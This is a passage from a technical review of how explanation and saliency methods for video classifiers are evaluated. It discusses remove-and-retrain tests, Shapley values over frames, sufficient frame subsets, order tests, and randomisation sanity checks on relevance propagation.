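If each feature has a little extra random error, a least-squares model learns approximately $\tfrac{1}{2}(x_2 - x_3)$, which equals $z$. It gives $x_3$ as much weight as $x_2$, although $x_3$ contains no signal. Setting $x_3$ to zero changes the output to $z + \tfrac{1}{2}n$, and accuracy at telling whether $z$ is positive falls from nearly 100% to about 85%. A model retrained without $x_3$ would use $x_2 - x_1$, which also equals $z$, and lose almost no accuracy. ROAR would therefore rate $x_3$ as unimportant, while ordinary deletion would rate it as important. The original model does depend on $x_3$, so deletion gives the correct result about faithfulness here.

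*GANMEX* (2020), a paper on explaining image classifiers, makes the related point that ROAR tests whether a method finds the key features of the dataset more than whether it explains the model. The retrained fish network had the same limitation.

Li and colleagues tried a variant called keep-and-retrain on video. It keeps only the highest-scored part of each clip, so accuracy should stay high if the map is good. They retrained a 3D convolutional network on clips from 24 classes of UCF101, with between 5% and 90% of the pixels kept. Their own method, STEP, came first at every level. It was well ahead at 5% and 10%, and Grad-CAM came closer from 30% upwards. They treated the test as a supplement because it needs so much computation.

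### Filling the gap so that it doesn't show

Retraining also lets information leak in a new way, because the new network can learn from the positions of the missing pixels, as *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) noted early on. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives a simple example in which the task is to say whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good map marks the object, and the test paints over it. The retrained network can still answer from which side the paint is on, so accuracy stays high and the good map gets a bad score.

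Let $C$ be the label, $M$ the mask of removed pixels and $x'$ the altered image. With $I$ for mutual information, the amount that one thing reveals about another, Rong and colleagues derive

$$I(x';C) = I(x';C \mid M) + I(M;C) - I(M;C \mid x').$$

The left side limits how accurate the retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels, which the test is supposed to measure. The second is the information in the shape of the mask, and the third is the information the mask would still add once the altered image is known. If the removed pixels are all the same grey, the mask is visible in the image, so the third term is zero and nothing offsets the second. The second term can be large. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a network given only the masks reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for one given the full images.

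In keep-and-retrain, the leak improves the map's score, because high accuracy counts as success. Some of STEP's lead at 5% could come from the shapes of its masks. Copied frames can also leak information, because exact duplicates show which frames the test removed. A network retrained on these clips could learn from the duplicates when the action happened or how long it lasted.

Rong and colleagues propose ROAD, short for "remove and debias". It replaces each removed pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with weights of 1/6 for the four direct neighbours and 1/12 for the diagonal ones, and adds a little noise. Where neighbours are missing too, it solves for all the missing pixels together. The filled-in pixels are much harder to spot than grey ones. They ranked eight saliency methods twice, once by removing the most important pixels first and once by removing the least important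 first. When removed pixels were filled with a fixed colour, the two rankings had a correlation of about zero. With ROAD, the correlation was 0.61 with retraining and 0.58 without. Retraining made little difference to the rankings (correlations of 0.84 and 0.94), so they recommend leaving it out, which cut the time to score one method from 65 minutes to 33 seconds.

ROAD thus has the advantage of testing the original network again. But agreement between rankings doesn't show that they are right, and *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023), in a version for a 2026 workshop, reports that ROAR and ROAD share a persistent bias towards blurry maps. This fits an earlier experiment in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), where smoothing a method's maps brought its ROAR result up to the level of Grad-CAM's, although smoothing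 adds no information about the network. One possible reason is that neighbouring pixels are so similar. If a map marks scattered pixels, the pixels around them still contain most of the information the test removed, and ROAD's averaging even puts it back. With a blurry map, the test removes a whole patch, which the surrounding pixels can't restore.

ROAD is difficult to extend to whole frames because a removed frame has no known pixels left. The neighbouring pixels used to fill it would have to come from the frames before and after, so the result would be close to interpolation, with the same two faint tails.

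### When the explainer and the test use the same replacement

Many explainers look for important frames by replacing frames and watching the confidence. If the test then uses the same replacement, they have an advantage over methods that never used it. For a set of kept frames $S$ and a replacement $r$, think of the confidence as

$$c_r(S) = e(S) + q_r(S),$$

where $e$ comes from the evidence in the frames and $q_r$ is a quirk of the replacement, such as a jump that happens to resemble the action. An explainer that picks $S$ because $c_r$ is high will tend to pick sets with a favourable $q_r$ as well. A gradient map gets no such help. In the same way, a classifier usually does better on its training clips than on new ones.

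Vasu and colleagues replace removed frames with the nearest kept frame, both when searching for frame masks and when scoring them. On the kitchen videos of EGTEA, their deletion AUC for frames was 0.25 (lower is better), while Extremal Perturbation and STEP, each with a frame mask added, got 0.77 and 0.79. The added masks were also much larger, so nobody knows how much of the gap comes from using the same replacement in the search and the test. Their lead on regions is less open to this criticism, because STEP and their own single-mask version also searched with blur and still had worse deletion scores.

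Wijayasingha's search is even closer to its test. It removes frames one at a time, always choosing the frame whose removal leaves confidence highest, and then ranks the frames in reverse order of removal. This nearly optimises the insertion curve directly. The search fills gaps with copied frames, and Wijayasingha names no other replacement for the insertion test. On V-JEPA 2, the method's insertion AUC was 0.783, compared with 0.605 for the best rival.

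If the claim is only that certain frames preserve the prediction when copies fill the gaps, searching with copies is the right way to find those frames, and a high score confirms that the search worked. But the score is misleading as evidence that the method is more faithful than Grad-CAM in general.

A fairer comparison would score every explainer under a replacement that it did not use during its search. The new replacement should differ in kind. Copying future frames instead of past ones would not be enough, because both create a stop and a jump. For instance, Wijayasingha's rankings could be tested with blurred frames, and Vasu and colleagues' frame masks with interpolated ones. Scoring random rankings under each replacement would also help. If every method scores no better than random, the new replacement is probably too harsh to distinguish the maps. If only one method loses its lead,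 that lead probably depended on the match between the replacements used in its search and in the original test.

STEP searches with blur, but in 2021 Li and colleagues scored it by replacing pixels with the average of the training data. On the 24 classes of UCF101, it still had the best insertion AUC on their 3D convolutional network, 0.80 against 0.75 for the runner-up. That lead can't come from using the same replacement in the search and the scoring. But blur and a flat average both erase detail, so a map tuned to one may have some advantage under the other.

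## Redundant frames, order and motion

A list of frame scores gives each frame one number, which works well if each frame contributes evidence independently of the others. But neighbouring frames often duplicate each other, and some cues exist only in the relation between frames. In these cases, even a correctly computed list can fail to describe what the network relies on.

### Dividing credit between near-copies

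In the earlier eight-frame clip, frames 3 and 4 are nearly identical. The network's confidence is 0.9 if it receives either of them and 0.2 if it receives neither. Removing only frame 3 doesn't change the confidence because frame 4 is still there, and vice versa. Removing one frame at a time therefore gives all eight frames an importance of 0.

The Shapley value gives a different answer. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a fair way to divide the reward of a cooperative game among its players. Here the players are the frames and the reward is the network's confidence. Let $N$ be the set of all $n$ frames and $f(S)$ the confidence when the network receives only the frames in $S$. The value of frame $i$ is

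$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\big].$$

The bracket is what frame $i$ adds to the frames in $S$. The fraction is the share of all orders of arrival in which exactly the frames in $S$ come before frame $i$. So $\phi_i$ is the average amount frame $i$ adds when the frames join an empty clip one by one in random order.

Frame 3 adds 0.7 if it arrives before frame 4 and nothing if it arrives after. Each happens in half of the orders, so

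$$\phi_3 = \tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.7 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 0 = 0.35.$$

Frame 4 also gets 0.35, and the other six frames get 0. The values add up to 0.7, the difference in confidence between the full clip and the empty one.

Both numbers are correct, but they answer different questions. The 0 answers "would the confidence change if only this frame were missing?" The 0.35 answers "how much of the total rise in confidence does this frame earn, averaged over all the ways of building up the clip?" Neither tells a reader that one of the two frames is enough. The Shapley value doesn't even distinguish this clip from one where the network needs two frames together, such as a distant view and a near one:

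| | Either frame is enough | The network needs both |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence with both, one or neither | 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 | 0.9, 0.2, 0.2 |
| Fall when one frame leaves the full clip | 0 | 0.7 |
| Rise when one frame joins the empty clip | 0.7 | 0 |
| Shapley value of each frame | **0.35** | **0.35** |

A score for the pair would distinguish the two cases. The quantity $f(\{i,j\}) - f(\{i\}) - f(\{j\}) + f(\emptyset)$ is −0.7 in the left column, where the frames can replace each other, and +0.7 in the right column, where they depend on each other. But an eight-frame clip has 28 pairs, and larger groups may matter too, so including these scores would make the explanation much longer than a list of frames.

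### Shapley values on real networks

Price and Damen (2020), in *Play Fair*, used Shapley values to explain two networks trained on Something-Something V2. They chose them because no other scores meet three conditions of fairness:

- The values of all frames add up to the difference between the full clip and no clip.
- Two frames that would add the same amount to every set of other frames get the same value.
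- If a frame always adds at least as much to one label as to another, its value for the first label is at least as high.

These are reasonable rules for dividing credit, but none of them requires the result to show which frames are interchangeable.

The exact calculation needs the model's confidence for every subset of frames, which means 256 subsets for an eight-frame clip. To avoid replacement frames, Price and Damen used a model that accepts any number of frames. It consists of small networks for one frame, two frames and so on up to eight, and it averages their outputs with equal weight for each length. Wijayasingha objects that the explanations apply only to this model. This matters for explaining TimeSformer, but less for explaining the Temporal Relational Network (TRN), the main network in Price and Damen's study, because TRN inspired the combination of several lengths. One eighth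 of the model's score for an eight-frame clip comes from frames taken one at a time, and that part can't depend on their order.

For longer clips, growing random subsets one frame at a time and reusing the results reduces the number of evaluations. A 49-frame video needs 49,000 instead of about $10^{14}$. On 16-frame clips, sampling fewer than 19% of the subsets gave values that correlated at 0.99 with the exact values.

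Price and Damen then removed frames from eight-frame clips, starting with the lowest-valued frames. On average, four of the eight frames lowered the score of the correct label, and TRN kept its accuracy with two frames left. Removing four frames raised accuracy by 20%, compared with 8% when the frames were ranked by Grad-CAM and 7% when they were ranked by Integrated Gradients.

These results don't show that six of the eight frames are useless. Price and Damen acknowledge that their ranking uses the correct label. If TRN gets a clip wrong, removing the frames that supported the wrong label can correct the answer, but only someone who already knows the correct label could choose those frames. The test also removes frames in the same way they were removed to calculate the values, so the ranking has the advantage described in the previous section.

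The Shapley value also gives equal weight to every size of subset. For an eight-frame clip, the effect of removing a frame from the full clip has a weight of only one eighth in that frame's value. Price and Damen found that frames added most to very short sequences and less and less to longer ones. Frames that duplicate each other would produce this pattern, but it also means the values largely describe how the model handles clips of only a few frames.

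How much the choice of method matters seems to depend on how the network combines frames. On TRN, the Shapley values correlated at only 0.60 with Integrated Gradients and 0.56 with Grad-CAM. On TSN, which pools the scores of separate frames, the correlations were 0.85 and 0.89. Methods probably agree more when a network treats frames separately, since they have less interaction between frames to divide up differently.

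One of their examples shows that a frame's score can depend on the order of the frames. For "plugging something into something", the later frames had the highest scores. Price and Damen explain that these frames distinguish the action from "plugging something into something but pulling it right out". A late frame is useful because the plug is still in the socket after someone put it there, but the list of scores shows only that the frame is important.

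### Grouping the copies first

If near-identical frames share credit, one solution is to merge them before dividing it. *MoCKEFA* (Wijayasingha, 2026, preprint) does this by grouping consecutive frames according to how much replacing them changes the network's output. It first replaces frames 1 and 2 with two copies of whichever changes the output less. It then tries to represent frames 1 to 3 with a single frame, and continues until the change exceeds a threshold, when it closes the group and starts another. It measures change by the gap between the highest logit and the average of the next three. Each group, represented by its keyframe, then becomes one player in the Shapley calculation.

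In the eight-frame example, frames 3 and 4 would ideally form one group with a value of 0.7. The same evidence can therefore score 0, 0.35 or 0.7, depending on whether the method removes single frames, divides credit among frames or divides it among groups. The group score is the easiest to understand. Grouping also reduces computation, because 16 frames have 65,536 subsets and four groups have only 16.

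Frame-by-frame Shapley values also reflect information that frames share, since each near-copy gets 0.35 even though neither has any unique information. Wijayasingha's claim that these values reflect only the unique information in each frame is therefore not quite right. The problem is that the value of each copy shrinks as the number of copies grows. Suppose one frame adds 0.3 by itself, and a group of four identical frames adds another 0.3 if at least one of them is present. The single frame gets 0.3 and each copy gets 0.075, so a ranking by frame makes the second piece of evidence look a quarter as important as the first.

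On UCF101, with the loosest threshold, an average of 3.7 keyframes preserved the predicted label for 98% of clips. On Something-Something V2, the average was 5.9 keyframes, and the label still changed for more than 10% of clips. Wijayasingha forms each group independently, starting from the original clip, so replacements that preserve the label individually can change it when combined.

The preprint compares rankings of the groups by removing groups from the shortened clips. These are the results for a V-JEPA network on Something-Something V2:

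| Scores used to rank the groups | AUC, lowest removed first (high is good) | AUC, highest removed first (low is good) |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values of groups | **0.550** | **0.340** |
| Shapley values of frames, averaged in each group | 0.516 | 0.380 |
| Occlusion of frames, averaged in each group | 0.471 | 0.439 |
| Grad-CAM, averaged in each group | 0.471 | 0.477 |
| Random order | about 0.46 | about 0.46 |

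The group values do better, but the comparison is unfair to the frame values. Averaging them within a group reproduces the problem that grouping should solve. In the example above, the four copies average 0.075, while their sum is the correct 0.3. Ranking the groups by sums might remove much of the gap. The test also uses clips made from the groups, which favors scores calculated for those groups.

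Grouping doesn't help with copies that are far apart. If someone claps twice, the two claps may look identical, but they fall into separate groups because each group covers a continuous stretch of the clip.

### Several sets that are each enough

In *Sufficient Frame Subsets for Video Understanding*, another preprint, Wijayasingha abandons single scores and looks for small sets of frames that preserve the prediction. A set $S$ counts as sufficient if the relative loss of confidence is at most 10%:

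$$\frac{f(x) - f(x_S)}{f(x)} \le 0.1.$$

The method finds a sufficient set using the backward search from the last section. At each step, it tries removing each remaining frame and drops the least important. After removing them all, it restores frames in reverse order until the set is sufficient. For 16 frames this takes $16 + 15 + \dots + 2 = 135$ runs of the network. The method then sets that set aside and repeats the search on the other frames until those left can no longer support the prediction.

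This correctly describes both clips in the first table. The search returns two sets, {3} and {4}, when either frame is enough, and the single set {2, 7} when the network requires both frames.

Because the sets can't overlap, the method misses some cases where only some of the frames in a set are replaceable. Suppose the network needs frame 2 and either frame 3 or frame 4. The search may find {2, 3} and set both frames aside. Frame 4 isn't enough alone, so the search stops. The result doesn't show that frame 4 could replace frame 3 or that nothing could replace frame 2.

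The search also produces the ranking that had an insertion AUC of 0.783 on V-JEPA 2, a score the search optimises almost directly. The AUC was 0.572 for random order, 0.511 for Grad-CAM and 0.468 for attention scores.

Surprisingly, Grad-CAM and attention did worse than random, possibly because they give similar scores to neighbouring frames. The first few frames restored are then near-copies, whereas a random order soon covers the whole clip. The best competing method, which scored 0.605, fits this explanation. It ranks frames by how well they represent the clip, using features from DINOv2, a separate image network, and doesn't use the classifier. But the same procedure with V-JEPA 2's own features scored only 0.528, so covering the clip can't be the whole explanation.

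Sampled Shapley values scored 0.573, no better than random. Frame-by-frame Shapley values, however, clearly beat random on the same dataset in the MoCKEFA experiments. The sampling may have been too coarse, or the approximation may matter more than the preprints suggest.

Some of the other numbers are unreliable. In the comparison of how well each method's sets preserve confidence, V-JEPA 2 and TimeSformer have identical values in all eight columns. The average set sizes for R3D on UCF101 also match those for V-JEPA 2 on Something-Something V2 at all six thresholds. Both matches are probably copying mistakes.

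Wijayasingha also reports that V-JEPA 2, which is 67% accurate, has an average of 3.6 separate sufficient sets per clip, while TimeSformer, which is 48% accurate, has 1.9. The preprint suggests that networks with more sets are more accurate because they can draw on more evidence. However, V-JEPA 2 received 16 frames and TimeSformer only eight, so V-JEPA 2 had more frames from which to form separate sets.

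Sets with only one frame are the most informative. Copies of that frame fill the entire clip, so the network gives the same answer for a still picture. Wijayasingha found that most sets for UCF101 had only one frame, and used them to examine why MC3-18 confused "handstand walking" with "handstand push-ups". The single frames that were enough for push-ups looked much like frames of people walking on their hands. This is good evidence that the network can answer "handstand push-ups" without using movement, which is what distinguishes the two actions.

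A second example is harder to interpret. V-JEPA 2 labelled a clip of someone *pretending* to put an object into a backpack as "stuffing something into something". The sets for this wrong answer came mostly from the early frames, so Wijayasingha concludes that the network overlooked the moment when the person took the object back. Yet a set that included this moment raised confidence in the correct label from 0.09 to 0.91. The network can evidently respond to that frame, so the other frames may have outweighed it. (The search had also picked this set because it favoured the correct label.)

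### Separate masks for where and when

A sufficient set says which frames are enough, but not whether the network needs the objects in them or the change from one to the next. The two masks of Vasu and colleagues, $M$ for regions and $m$ for frames, are meant to separate these. If $\tilde x$ is a blurred copy of the clip, the network receives

$$x'_t = M_t \odot x_t + (1 - M_t) \odot \tilde x_t, \qquad \hat x_t = \begin{cases} x'_t & \text{if } m_t > 0.5,\\ x'_{j(t)} & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

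where $j(t)$ is the nearest kept frame, so the clip freezes wherever the frame mask drops a frame. The search looks for masks that keep confidence in both the object and the action high, and penalises masks that exceed a size limit. The penalty in STEP, the older learned-mask method, also pushes a mask to use its full allowance. Vasu and colleagues charge nothing for staying below it. They add a penalty for marking regions in dropped frames, since the network never receives those regions.

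They report good results on EPIC-Kitchens, a set of videos filmed by people cooking at home. On TSM, a convolutional network, freezing the highest-scored frames first gave a deletion AUC of 0.21 for the action label, compared with 0.50 for Extremal Perturbation with an added frame mask. Their mask kept 24.5% of the frames, while Extremal Perturbation's kept 61.5%. Keeping only their selected frames preserved 98% of predictions, and freezing those frames changed 62%. So the selected frames were nearly always sufficient for the prediction and were necessary for about 60% of clips, at least when copied frames fill the gaps, as they did in the search.

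On Something-Something V2, where movement matters most, the frames kept for TSM preserved only 13% of predictions, even though the deletion AUC was an excellent 0.11. The network needed these frames, but they were usually not enough to reproduce its prediction. The mask kept fewer than two of the eight frames on average, and a clip built from two frames contains only one change.

The labels in this dataset don't divide into an object and an action, so Vasu and colleagues add a term that pulls the frame mask towards frames with a lot of optical flow. In a trial on 50 clips, the correlation between the mask and the flow was 0.37 with this term and −0.21 without it, so without the term the mask gave slightly more weight to frames with less movement. The term makes the masks look more plausible, but that improvement comes from the researchers' expectations and not from the network. The term also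 raised the share of preserved predictions from 18% to 47%, although part of this increase must come from the masks growing from 38% to 67% of the frames.

Vasu and colleagues also used the frame masks to look for shortcuts. The network predicted "wash" for five of 200 clips from EGTEA, the other kitchen dataset. The masks for these five kept an average of 0.8 frames out of eight, while the network was about 90% confident. They suspect that it recognises washing from a sink or running water. They add that the mask alone doesn't establish a shortcut, and five clips is a very small sample.

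An average of 0.8 kept frames over five clips comes to four frames in total, so the mask kept none for at least one clip. With no kept frame to copy, the published formula copies from the dropped frames, possibly a different one for each position, so some movement may remain. The researchers suggest a better test: fill the clip with its most informative single frame and see whether confidence in "wash" stays high. They don't report having run it.

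### Reversing, shuffling and freezing

The proposed test belongs to a family that changes the order of a clip instead of removing parts of the picture. Reversing plays the frames backwards, shuffling puts them in random order, and freezing repeats one frame throughout. Suppose four networks all label a clip "picking up a cup", each for a different reason:

| What the network uses | Reversed | Shuffled | Frozen |
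|---|---|---|---|
| The kitchen in the background | No change | No change | No change |
| The set of cup positions, in any order | No change | No change | Confidence falls |
| The amount of movement | No change | Confidence changes | Confidence falls |
| The cup's upward direction | Answer becomes "putting down" | Confidence falls | Confidence falls |

No single test separates all four. Freezing removes seven pictures as well as the movement, so a fall doesn't prove that the network uses motion. Shuffling keeps every picture but adds jumps that real videos don't have. Reversing often changes the clip least, because it keeps every picture and the size of every step, and the result can look natural. If the network's confidence shifts to "putting down" when "picking up" runs backwards, the network has responded to direction. If the confidence spreads over unrelated labels instead, reversal may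 just have made the clip hard to classify. Reversal is less suitable for actions such as pouring, because the water would flow upwards.

Mänttäri, Broomé and colleagues, in *Interpreting Video Features*, used reversal and freezing in 2020 to compare I3D with a C-LSTM, a network that reads frames one after another and updates a memory. They first reversed whole clips and measured the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 at best:

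| | Something-Something V2, forwards | Something-Something V2, reversed | KTH, forwards | KTH, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I3D | 0.43 | **0.09** | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| C-LSTM | 0.23 | **0.05** | 0.84 | 0.78 |

KTH contains six simple actions, such as boxing, clapping and running, which mostly look alike played forward or backward. The contrast shows that the same kind of network can depend heavily on direction when trained on one dataset and hardly at all when trained on another. However, the fall on Something-Something V2 could reflect either confusion or correct recognition of the reversed movement. A network that classifies a reversed "left to right" clip as "right to left" has identified the movement correctly, but its prediction is marked wrong because the clip keeps its original label.

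Mänttäri and colleagues also tested parts of clips by freezing or reversing frames selected by a learned mask. The mask had one number per frame, and a penalty favoured short, continuous stretches. On one clip of handclapping, freezing lowered I3D's confidence from 0.999 to 0.026, while reversal left it at 0.999. I3D therefore needed the movement but not its direction, which makes sense because a clap looks the same backwards. The C-LSTM's confidence stayed above 0.99 under both changes, so the model could recognise clapping in that clip without the movement the mask had selected.

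Reversing only part of a clip can understate how much a classifier relies on the direction of motion. For a clip of "moving something up", reversing the selected frames lowered I3D's confidence only from 0.804 to 0.667. The other frames stayed in place and may still have shown the object low at the start and high at the end.

Saha and colleagues compared moving and still versions of concepts instead of clips. They collected short videos of moving tennis rackets and players, and still pictures of the same things repeated as videos. For each concept, they found a direction in the network's internal features that separates it from random examples, then tested whether shifting the features along that direction would raise the score for "playing tennis". In the last layer of a Video Swin Transformer, the moving versions mattered far more than the still ones. This is some evidence that a network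 trained on Kinetics-400 can use motion, even though it often doesn't need to. But the study covers only one label, and sensitivity to a direction in the features doesn't show that any particular clip would be classified differently without movement.

### The same scores for two different networks

Frame scores can miss order completely. Take eight frames of a rising cup, each showing it a little higher than the last. Network P counts the number $k$ of different heights it sees. Network Q counts the upward steps between consecutive frames and subtracts the downward ones, which gives $u$. Their confidence in "picking up" is

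$$f_P = 0.5 + 0.45 \times \frac{k-1}{7}, \qquad f_Q = 0.5 + 0.45 \times \frac{u}{7},$$

and both return 0.5 if they receive no frames. For the full clip, $k = 8$ and $u = 7$, so both are 95% confident.

Suppose some frames are removed and the gaps are either closed or filled with copies of the last kept frame. The $k$ different frames left in their original order always have $k-1$ upward steps and no downward ones, so the two networks give the same output for every subset. Every method based on those outputs must therefore give the same result for both. Each frame has a Shapley value of $0.45/8 \approx 0.056$, and removing any one frame lowers confidence by 0.064. A single frame gives 0.5, the same as no frames. Any seven frames are sufficient by the 10% rule. Deletion and insertion tests can't distinguish the networks either, because every ranking of the frames gets the same AUC.

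Yet if the clip runs backwards, P's output stays at 0.95 while Q's drops to 0.05. The order of the frames has no effect on P, whereas each frame affects Q only through its place in that order. A gradient map might differ between the two networks, but it would still have only one number per frame, so it couldn't show that the cup is higher in one frame than in an earlier one.

An explanation of a network that uses temporal cues should include the result of an order test along with its list of frames, even when those frames are a sufficient set. In the clip of something approaching, Wijayasingha's search found a distant view and a near one. Swapping those two frames would show whether the network needs the approach itself or only two views of different sizes.

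An order test could also help with the zebrafish network. Shuffling its 85 flow frames wouldn't create artificial jumps in the flow, because each flow frame already contains a finished measurement of movement. If the network only adds up movement, with similar weights for every flow frame, shuffling should hardly change its confidence. That result would count strongly against Breier and Onken's claim that the network recognises characteristic patterns of swimming. A large fall in confidence would be less conclusive, because every training clip starts shortly before the bout and the network may just rely on movement occurring at a certain time. Shuffling only the flow frames within the bout would reduce that problem.

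## Randomised models and controls that ignore the clip

Unlike the removal and order tests, which change the clip, a randomisation test changes the network. It replaces the learned weights with random numbers and computes the saliency map again for the same clip. If the map hardly changes, it can't show what the network learned.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues introduced the test for still images in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). It starts at the last layer, which computes the scores for the labels, and works down to the first:

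1. Compute the map for the trained network.
2. Randomise the weights of the last layer and compute the map again.
3. Randomise the next layer down as well, and continue until no learned weights remain.
4. Compare each new map with the original, for instance by structural similarity (SSIM), which is 1 for identical pictures.

A related test keeps all the weights and checks whether the map changes when it is computed for a different label. Attention rollout would fail this test because its maps don't depend on the label.

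Adebayo and colleagues reported that Guided Backprop failed their randomisation test because its maps stayed the same after they randomised the network's last layer, which made its answers meaningless. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) found a bug in Adebayo and colleagues' code that had also kept the maps identical when the randomisation reached the early layers. The bug led to an overstated result, but Sixt and colleagues confirmed that Guided Backprop ignores the last layers.

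### Why some maps ignore the last layers

Sixt and colleagues also found the problem in Deep Taylor Decomposition and most other methods that change the rules of the backward pass. They used 200 photographs and several image networks, including the standard VGG-16 and ResNet-50. When they replaced the correct label with a random one, the maps from these methods had an SSIM very close to 1, compared with 0.4 to 0.8 for the other methods.

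The main cause is the $z^+$ rule, which is the proportional rule of relevance propagation with only the positive contributions. The shares that one layer hands down form a matrix $Z_l$, so the whole backward pass is a product:

$$R_{\text{input}} = Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_n\, R_{\text{output}}.$$

No entry in these matrices is negative. Take two units per layer, each passing 60% of its relevance to one unit below and 40% to the other. One label starts with all its relevance on the first unit, the other with all of it on the second:

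| Layers passed | Map for label 1 | Map for label 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.4, 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.52, 0.48 | 0.48, 0.52 |
| 3 | 0.504, 0.496 | 0.496, 0.504 |

The difference shrinks to a fifth at every layer. Negative shares can prevent this. If each unit passed on shares of 2 and −1, which also add up to 1, the maps after one layer would be (2, −1) and (−1, 2), further apart than at the start.

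Sixt and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, a long product of non-negative matrices approaches a matrix of rank one, which turns every starting vector into a multiple of the same vector. The last layer can then change only the map's overall strength, which software usually removes by rescaling. Convergence is slower in convolutional layers, where each filter mixes only neighbouring positions.

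The criticism doesn't cover every form of relevance propagation:

| Rule or method | Does it ignore later layers? |
|---|---|
| $z^+$ rule, standard in Deep Taylor for layers with non-negative inputs | Yes, by proof and in tests |
| Deep Taylor's two rules for other inputs ($w^2$ and bounded-input) | Yes, by the same proof |
| Positive shares weighted 2, negative shares weighted 1 | Yes, in tests |
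| Guided Backprop | Yes, in tests, but for a different reason |
| Signed proportional rule in the last layers, $z^+$ in the convolutional ones | Partly: on VGG-16 the map changes only coarsely |
| Signed proportional rule throughout | No, it equals gradient times input in common networks |
| Plain gradients, Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM, occlusion, LIME | No |

Guided Backprop sets negative values to zero during its backward pass, so the pass isn't a simple product of matrices. Sixt and colleagues cite an analysis indicating that Guided Backprop tends to reconstruct the input instead of explaining the decision.

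Later papers accept this finding but interpret it differently. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of saliency methods, lists failure on such checks as the typical fault of modified backward rules. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) notes that these methods have still helped to detect spurious cues. It argues that their maps represent the input information used in a decision and shouldn't be read as importance scores.

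### The theory behind Deep Taylor

Supporters of relevance propagation have cited the Deep Taylor derivation as a reason to trust the method's maps. *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Sixt and Landgraf, 2022) examines that derivation, which depends on the choice of root points, the inputs at which a unit's value is zero.

Most of these networks compute functions made of straight pieces joined at corners, and the calculation is exact only if the root point lies on the same piece as the input. For example, a unit that returns $\max(0, a-1)$ has the value 2 when $a=3$. The root point $a=1$ is at the edge of the piece containing the input, where the slope is 1, and gives $1 \times (3-1) = 2$, the full value. The unit's value is also zero at $a=0$, but the slope there is zero, so using that root point would give $0 \times (3-0) = 0$.

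Sixt and Landgraf prove that working layer by layer doesn't enlarge the region in which the root points may lie. If the root points stay constant within a piece, Deep Taylor gives the gradient times the distance from the root point, which is close to the simple method it was meant to improve on. If they vary with the input, the theory can justify almost any map.

They also tested four common rules on a small network with random weights, using 1,000 inputs. None of the rules always chose root points on the right piece. For one rule, only 38.7% of the root points even had the same slope as the input, and at 13.9% of them the network's output was exactly the same as at the input. One untrained network is enough to refute a general guarantee, but it doesn't show how often the rules go wrong in trained networks.

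The $z^+$ rule is a definite calculation, so good test results could justify its maps despite the faulty derivation. But the test results count against it. Sixt and Landgraf repeated a study that had used pictures and questions about the objects in them, and had claimed that Deep Taylor was free of the problem. The maps looked the same for the right answer, a wrong answer and a different question.

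### When randomisation misleads

Binder and colleagues replied in 2023 that randomising from the top layer down can mislead. This could happen because the lower layers keep their learned weights until the end. Suppose two units just below the randomised layers have values of 10 and 1. If the new weights above them come from a normal distribution centred on zero, the first unit contributes more to the output than the second in about 94% of draws. The partly randomised network still depends mostly on whatever activates the first unit, so a faithful map should still mark it.

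High similarity after randomising a few layers is therefore not automatically a failure. Comparing methods on the same randomised network is more informative, because the same activations survive for all of them. The objection does not apply to the label test, which keeps every weight at its learned value, so the near-identical maps for random labels are the stronger evidence against Deep Taylor.

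### Consequences for the fish maps

Breier and Onken used Guided Backprop as a second check on their fish maps, and the criticism certainly applies to that check. For Deep Taylor, they name the software, version 1.0.8 of the iNNvestigate toolbox, but not the propagation rules. Sixt and colleagues ran their tests with the same toolbox, so the fish maps probably come from the criticised rules, but this is an inference.

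If it is right, a clip's map for "prey" would look almost the same as its map for "spontaneous", and the difference between the two average maps would come from the clips and the early layers. For example, if the early layers respond to moving gel, the corner could be bright in the map even though the later layers ignore it. The corner's lopsidedness doesn't rule this out, because an early filter can respond more strongly to one movement than to its mirror image.

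This criticism doesn't apply to the plain gradient, whose map also highlighted the corner. Most of the evidence that the network responded to the gel therefore comes from a check that Breier and Onken treated as supplementary.

They report no test with random weights or another label. Their whole heatmap analysis took about 50 minutes on an ordinary processor, so repeating it with a randomised last layer would have taken little time. The result would need a benchmark, though, because in a clip where only the tail moves, a map of gradient times input will be bright almost only at the tail, even for a random network. Deep Taylor's maps should count as failing if randomisation changes them much less than it changes the gradient-times-input maps.

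The label test can also mislead when there are only two labels. Their probabilities add up to 1, so the gradient of one is the negative of the other. A map of absolute gradients would therefore be identical for both labels, even if it were correct. Gradients of the raw scores before softmax don't have this problem.

### READ and its two controls

Randomisation shows whether a map depends on the network at all. A content-free control, a map made without using the clip or the network, shows how well a map can score on a test without that dependence. Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues (2026), in *READ*, used two such controls to evaluate a new method for VideoMamba, the state-space network that processes patches one after another and updates a running summary. One assigns random scores, and the other always marks the centre of the picture.

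VideoMamba computes the label from a classification token at the start of the sequence. The forward scan reaches this token before any patch, so information from the clip arrives through the backward scan, which ends there. For a given clip, the numbers that control each step of the scan are fixed. If $A_n$ is the fraction of the state that survives step $n$ and $B_n x_n$ is what the patch at that step adds, the final state is

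$$h_N = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \big(A_N A_{N-1} \cdots A_{n+1}\big)\, B_n x_n.$$

Each term is one patch's contribution after all later steps have weakened it. READ measures how far each contribution pushes the network towards the label and adds the results over all layers. It also corrects for a small convolution that mixes neighbouring patches before the scan, and lowers scores where contributions cancel. A frame's score is the average over its patches, divided by the square root of how much could have reached the token from that frame, regardless of what the frame showed.

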